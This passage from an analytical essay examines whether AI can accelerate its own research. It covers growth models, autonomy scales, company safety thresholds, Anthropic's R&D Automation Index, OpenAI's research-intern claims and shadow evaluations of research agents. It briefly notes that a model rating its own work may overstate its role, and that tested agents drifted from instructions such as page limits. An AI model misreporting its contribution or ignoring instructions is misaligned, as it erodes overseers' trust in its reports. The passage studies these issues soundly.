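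For AI software, the answer depends on what counts as research effort. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so software efficiency doubled about 1.5 times a year. If the number of researchers doubled every year and only people count as research effort, λ/β is 1.5 and a fully automated loop would speed up. But the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, or two doublings. If computing power for experiments grew equally fast and was the main driver of progress, λ/β is 0.75 and the loop would slow down. These rough calculations suggest that the dispute is largely about whether researchers or experiments are the scarce resource.

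The DeepMind team leans towards the view that ideas getting harder to find would slow progress only slightly. Hiring and training 18 times as many people takes decades, whereas a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The team also estimates that normal growth in *effective compute*, which combines more spending, better hardware and better software, would allow 18 times as many copies at the same cost in a bit more than a year. As it acknowledges, this is somewhat optimistic, because part of the growth comes from spending more. Without that part, its figures imply growth of 4.5 times a year, so an 18-fold increase would take nearly two years.

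That is still very fast compared with training people. But the argument covers only the thinking part of research, as the team also says. With 18 times as many researchers and the same number of chips, the researchers could spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

### Self-improvement as a level

Some people would settle the question by making self-improvement part of the scale. Przemyslaw Chojecki does this in two preprints, published about two weeks apart, that both use the name "Autonomous AI scale". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes self-improvement the mark of level 2, while *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) makes it the mark of level 4.

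| Level | November 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fixed automation | narrow systems that need human oversight at every step |
| 1 | a language model that acts as an agent | systems that use tools for specific tasks |
| 2 | self-improving AI | broadly capable assistants with short memories |
| 3 | "baby AGI", which improves itself in several domains | agents that plan, learn and adapt in many areas |
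| 4 | full AGI, which matches professionals in every family of tasks and keeps improving | "AGI", which sustains autonomous self-improvement across varied tests |

A forecast of "level 2 by 2027" would therefore mean a self-improving system under November's version of the scale and a good assistant under December's. A program that steadily improved its own performance in a single domain, such as coding, might reach level 2 in November's version but only level 1 in December's.

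The November version has concrete tests. To reach level 2, a system must have a positive *self-improvement coefficient*, κ, for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain. κ is the capability gained per unit of resources, such as money or chip time. The system must also keep at least 80% of its original score for seven days, without human repairs, while testers change the websites and software around it.

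The November preprint also has a sensible way of crediting a system for its own changes. Suppose a system adds a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while a frozen copy tested alongside it rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The system gets credit for only 0.04 of the 0.06 gain. That credit shrinks further if people helped propose, carry out or check the change.

A positive κ is a weak requirement, though. Suppose a system's score rises from 0.40 to 0.42 with the first $10,000 spent and from 0.42 to 0.43 with the next $10,000. Its κ has halved but is still positive, so the system meets the requirement even though its self-improvement is slowing. Chojecki also proposes measuring whether κ rises or falls as the system uses more resources, which would come much closer to testing whether λ exceeds β.

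The December version defines κ as capability gained per unit of time, so a company could double κ by doubling its spending, without its system becoming any better at improving itself. This κ is also positive for an ordinary model whenever training improves it, including training on human feedback. The word "autonomous" in the description of level 4 therefore has to exclude nearly everything that AI companies already do.

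Both versions are also poorly suited to rating a very capable system that doesn't change. Suppose a model matches professionals at every task, but its developers have frozen it for safety reasons. In the November version, levels 2, 3 and 4 require self-improvement, so the model can't rise above level 1, the same level as simple agents built on language models. Its overall score would be zero, because the formula multiplies the scores on ten axes and the model would score zero on one of them, self-revision. In the December version, it could reach level 3 at most.

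Both versions make self-improvement part of the definition of AGI, so they can't be used to ask whether AGI leads to self-improvement. A forecaster who wants to know whether a system that can do every job will also start an intelligence explosion needs to define the ability and the explosion separately. The November preprint includes a theorem that a level 3 agent will become superintelligent if it improves fast enough. This doesn't settle the question, because people who expect self-improvement to fade deny that the agent will keep improving fast enough.

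It seems better to rate self-improvement on its own scale, as "Levels of AGI" does with autonomy, because a capability level describes what a system can do today and κ describes how quickly that is changing.

### The OECD's scenarios

The OECD's nine scales don't include self-improvement, but Hobbs and colleagues treat it as one of the things that could move AI up the scales. They list the use of AI in AI development among the uncertain inputs to progress, along with computing power, data and better algorithms. In their Progress Accelerates scenario, AI coding assistants contribute increasingly to AI development. In the superintelligence variant, AI may also do some of the research.

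They acknowledge that shortages of energy or computing power, or a lack of easy discoveries, could limit the gains from these contributions. They also cite trials with conflicting results even on whether coding assistants make programmers faster.

Their projections of task length quantify the possible acceleration but don't separate out AI's contribution. Progress Accelerates assumes that each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, and Progress Slows assumes that each takes 30% longer. If task length rises in proportion to *A* and AI does all the research, λ exceeds β by about 0.15 in Progress Accelerates, while β exceeds λ by about 0.38 in Progress Slows. If each doubling continued to take 10% less time than the last indefinitely, growth would be hyperbolic, but the projections stop in mid-2030.

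Treating self-improvement as a cause avoids confusing a system's ability with its rate of change. But the nine ratings then leave out the share of AI research that AI does, which a forecaster would want to know. Two worlds could have identical ratings in 2028 but progress very differently over the next two years if people do nearly all the AI research in one and AI does most of it in the other. The OECD could publish this share next to the nine ratings without making it a tenth ability.

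### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four possible routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence, one of which is recursive self-improvement. They expect these routes would run in parallel and could strengthen one another.

| Route | How it could lead to superintelligence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | how much capability the extra scale buys |
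| A new paradigm | researchers find a very different kind of algorithm or hardware | nearly everything, because breakthroughs are so hard to predict |
| Groups of agents | many AGI systems work together, as people do in companies and markets | how abilities emerge in large groups |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | whether growth explodes, tapers off or does something in between |

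They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also be perhaps ten times as fast. The 2010 cut-off fixes the tools the experts may use, which makes this standard more definite than the OECD's "above 5", though nobody could run the test directly.

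Scaling and groups of agents could meet this standard even if λ is less than β. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, companies could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run now. Each copy might be no cleverer than a person, but together they could have the working capacity of many research institutes. How much cleverer the group would be than a single copy depends on how well the copies cooperate. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, while human groups benefit from members who know different things.

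Some obstacles would affect every route from AGI to superintelligence, such as the limits governments might place on AI development after a serious accident. Others would affect only some routes. If experiments became harder, for example, recursive improvement would slow, but a company could still run more copies of the AGI it already had. A forecaster who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely could therefore still expect superintelligence within a decade or two of AGI.

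## What measurements of AI research by AI show

The largest AI companies rate self-improvement separately from general capability. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for it, and in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their own research is done by AI.

### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it can fully automate AI research. This can be shown by either an agent that is a superhuman research scientist or an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of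 the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work. Anthropic now also looks for a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of AI progress. Its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling.

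Some of these thresholds are defined by the role an AI can fill, and others by how fast research progresses. Speed is closer to what people worry about, since a laboratory could have an AI doing a junior researcher's work around the clock and still make progress at the usual rate. But a company can confirm a speed-up only after it has happened, and three months at five times the 2024 pace equals fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI therefore has good reason to treat a superhuman AI research scientist as a warning sign too.

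The two companies also require different speedups. Tripling the pace of progress for a year with AI would pass Anthropic's test but fail OpenAI's speed test.

Showing that the pace of progress has doubled also requires a scale with equal steps, such as Epoch's index if its statistical model is right. To work out how much of the increase came from AI rather than from new chips and staff, researchers then need an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

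METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows why the choice of threshold matters. It objects that Anthropic's argument about the risk from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 overlooks the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. A company that watched only for full automation could miss a period in which its researchers, with AI's help, worked three times as fast. The review also cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

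### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the most important levels.

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | large parts of a task, under close human direction |
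| AL4, "leads" | most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person |

The ratings come from internal work records, such as Slack messages. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or higher. At least 64% was therefore at AL3 itself. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

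The 26% is the share of work at or above a given level, which can be calculated on an ordinal scale. But if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement can raise this share quickly by moving them all to AL4.

Claude's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team completes 100 pieces of work a month, all led by people. Claude then makes it easy to run 35 extra analyses that nobody would have done before, and it leads all of them. Claude now leads 35 of 135 pieces of work, or 26%, while people still lead 100. The extra analyses may be valuable, but they are probably worth less than the average piece of work, or someone would have done them already.

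The main weakness is that Anthropic used its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of standard methods. Language models can disagree a good deal when they apply the same rubric to the same tasks, as Yin and colleagues found for occupations. A model may also overrate work done by itself or another Anthropic model, or credit itself with an idea that a researcher suggested in person but never posted in Slack.

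If Claude always overstated its role by the same amount, the index would be too high, but most of its rise since February would still be real. The trend would be in doubt if a more lenient model had rated the later work. Anthropic could check this by having one model rate both months and having people rate a sample without seeing the model's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to that of its employees. Those evaluators would be well placed to run the check.

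A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error without evidence that the rater was very lenient. It is good evidence that researchers delegate much bigger pieces of work than they did at the start of the year, but it doesn't show what they gained by doing so.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

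The supporting figures mostly measure how much researchers use agents. In mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of AI inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked.

The 3.1 workdays are about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work, rather than three extra colleagues. Running time also doesn't measure output, because an agent can spend six hours pursuing a bad idea. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

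OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded at researchers' requests and to group the requests by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 35% without help.

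The count of interventions doesn't distinguish a one-line reminder from a complete change of plan. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks of several days probably need more still. This is consistent with the claim to have an intern because the definition allows for human direction, but that allowance also makes the claim fairly easy to satisfy. A definition that allowed only, say, ten minutes of supervision per day of work would be much harder to meet.

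People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of the text that its agents produce is high-level planning, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown a lot. Several teams have seen fewer visitors at their office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

### A test with unpublished research questions

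Both companies measured work that their own researchers had chosen to delegate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on running a whole project. In their method, *shadow evaluation*, they give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet and ask the paper's authors to review the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

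They think this avoids some faults of the usual tests. Most benchmarks for AI research ask an agent to improve a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small model, so they don't test how well it chooses what to investigate. Submitting AI-written papers to peer review tests more, but reviewers are often inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

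The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other studied models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data fall outside what such a model can handle. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for running experiments, a computer and web access.

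| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

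The research itself was poor. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures.

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets.
- They answered criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.
- They didn't abandon a failing approach and start again.
- They managed their resources badly, and left more than half of the model budget unspent.
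- They gradually stopped following instructions, including the conference's page limit.

The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried several ways to detect changes in data, failed, and then argued that no signal inside the model could reveal them. The researcher who reviewed that paper called this inference "a huge leap".

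Both agents could ask a second AI to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. This could mean that AI is better at judging research than at doing it, or that the AI reviewer rejects everything. Because there were only two papers and both were bad, we can't tell which explanation is right.

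The team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex, to check whether the original harness had caused the failures. This agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, it would take a large bias to turn a good paper into a 1 out of 6, and the AI reviewer, which had no paper of its own to defend, also judged the papers weak. The standard is a more serious limit, because most papers that people send to top conferences fail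 it too, and a laboratory could benefit greatly from agents that never write a publishable paper. The team also hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, so the result describes models that were no longer the best available when it appeared in August.

The result is compatible with OpenAI's claim. A system that can't run a project can still be useful as an intern, doing well-defined tasks while someone else notices when the project isn't making progress.

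### Share of the work and speed of the work

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces more code than people can comfortably check. This is the limit on partial automation described earlier.

The R&D Automation Index is consistent with very different speed-ups. Suppose its shares were shares of working time, with each step waiting for the previous one. Assume generously that the 26% of work led by Claude takes no time, that 64% is at AL3, and that the remaining 10% goes no faster than before.

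| How much faster AL3 work goes | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| no faster | 1.35 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 times | 3.8 times |

The same index value could thus mean that research is a third faster or nearly four times as fast. Whether the speed-up exceeds two depends almost entirely on how much time people save when they *collaborate* with Claude, which the index doesn't measure. If a quarter of each project were also spent waiting for training runs, the 2.4 in the table would fall to about 1.8.

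Direct measures of productivity also vary widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times |
| Gain that Anthropic staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times |
| Gain that technical workers reported in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |

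The amount of code is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it tracks progress least closely, since twice as much code may contain the same number of good ideas. Self-reports track progress more closely but tend to be too high. A 2025 METR study found that AI actually slowed experienced programmers down.

Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity doesn't measure the speed of AI progress, which also depends on computing power. OpenAI doesn't expect its overall pace to keep up with its usage figures. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, however high the scores.

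### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, it happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

1. the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, in the long run (the ratio λ/β in the earlier growth model);
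2. the gain in research effort from more capable AI;
3. the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms.

They set the first quantity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index and estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point of capability. At that rate, one extra point leads to 15% more research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency by about 15%, which adds about one more point.

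They estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, so each point leads to a little over half of another and the loop fades. Staff would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach 15% per point.

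The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it is for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Using the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey instead would give 4% per point. Errors in the size of the gain therefore don't seem to change the conclusion.

It is much more sensitive to errors in the others. The same paper's estimates of algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold per year when they include everything done after the first stage of training. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, the first quantity would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. A fourfold gain in productivity would then be enough for the loop to sustain itself, but a twofold gain would not. The calculation also leaves out a second loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

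The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10% in total and the next eight produced the rest of the gain, each later point raised productivity by more than 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop appears to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is best read as weak evidence that the threshold hadn't been reached, but better data would make the method much stronger. They ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

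This test differs from Anthropic's. AI could double the pace of progress once and then add nothing further, which would cross Anthropic's threshold without being self-sustaining. A loop could also become self-sustaining while progress was only slightly faster than before, and reach the doubling later.

Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, the other would still use as much as before, so overall efficiency would double and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and expect them because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

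### Research compared with other domains

Some people expect AI to master AI research while it is still well below human level elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think a version of this is likely. They distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones help AI to improve AI, so it could rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check while improving slowly at everything else.

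The measurements so far support this for the engineering in AI research, but much less for the rest. Agents write most of the code at Anthropic, monitor training runs at OpenAI, and carried out every experiment in the shadow evaluations. But OpenAI's agents do little high-level planning, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at deciding when to change course.

Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But choosing the next step well is different from managing a project well. An agent could choose well at nearly every step and still waste a week because it never decided to start again.

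Comparisons with other fields are harder, because nobody has used the same scale to rate AI's share of the work in fields such as law or accounting. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies are clearly far ahead of such firms in using AI. That lead may be weak evidence about AI's competence in different fields, since AI companies' staff get the newest models first, know how to use them and can spend hundreds of dollars a day on them. A law firm with the same advantages might also hand over a quarter of its work to AI.

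How well agents do a task also doesn't seem to depend on whether the task is part of AI research. In an earlier experiment by some of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Agents have also become much better at reproducing published studies. Like the engineering in AI research, these tasks have a clear sign of success, such as an app that runs or a number that matches. On present evidence, AI is ahead at work that it can check, both inside and outside AI research, and AI research as a whole so far fits the jagged profile.
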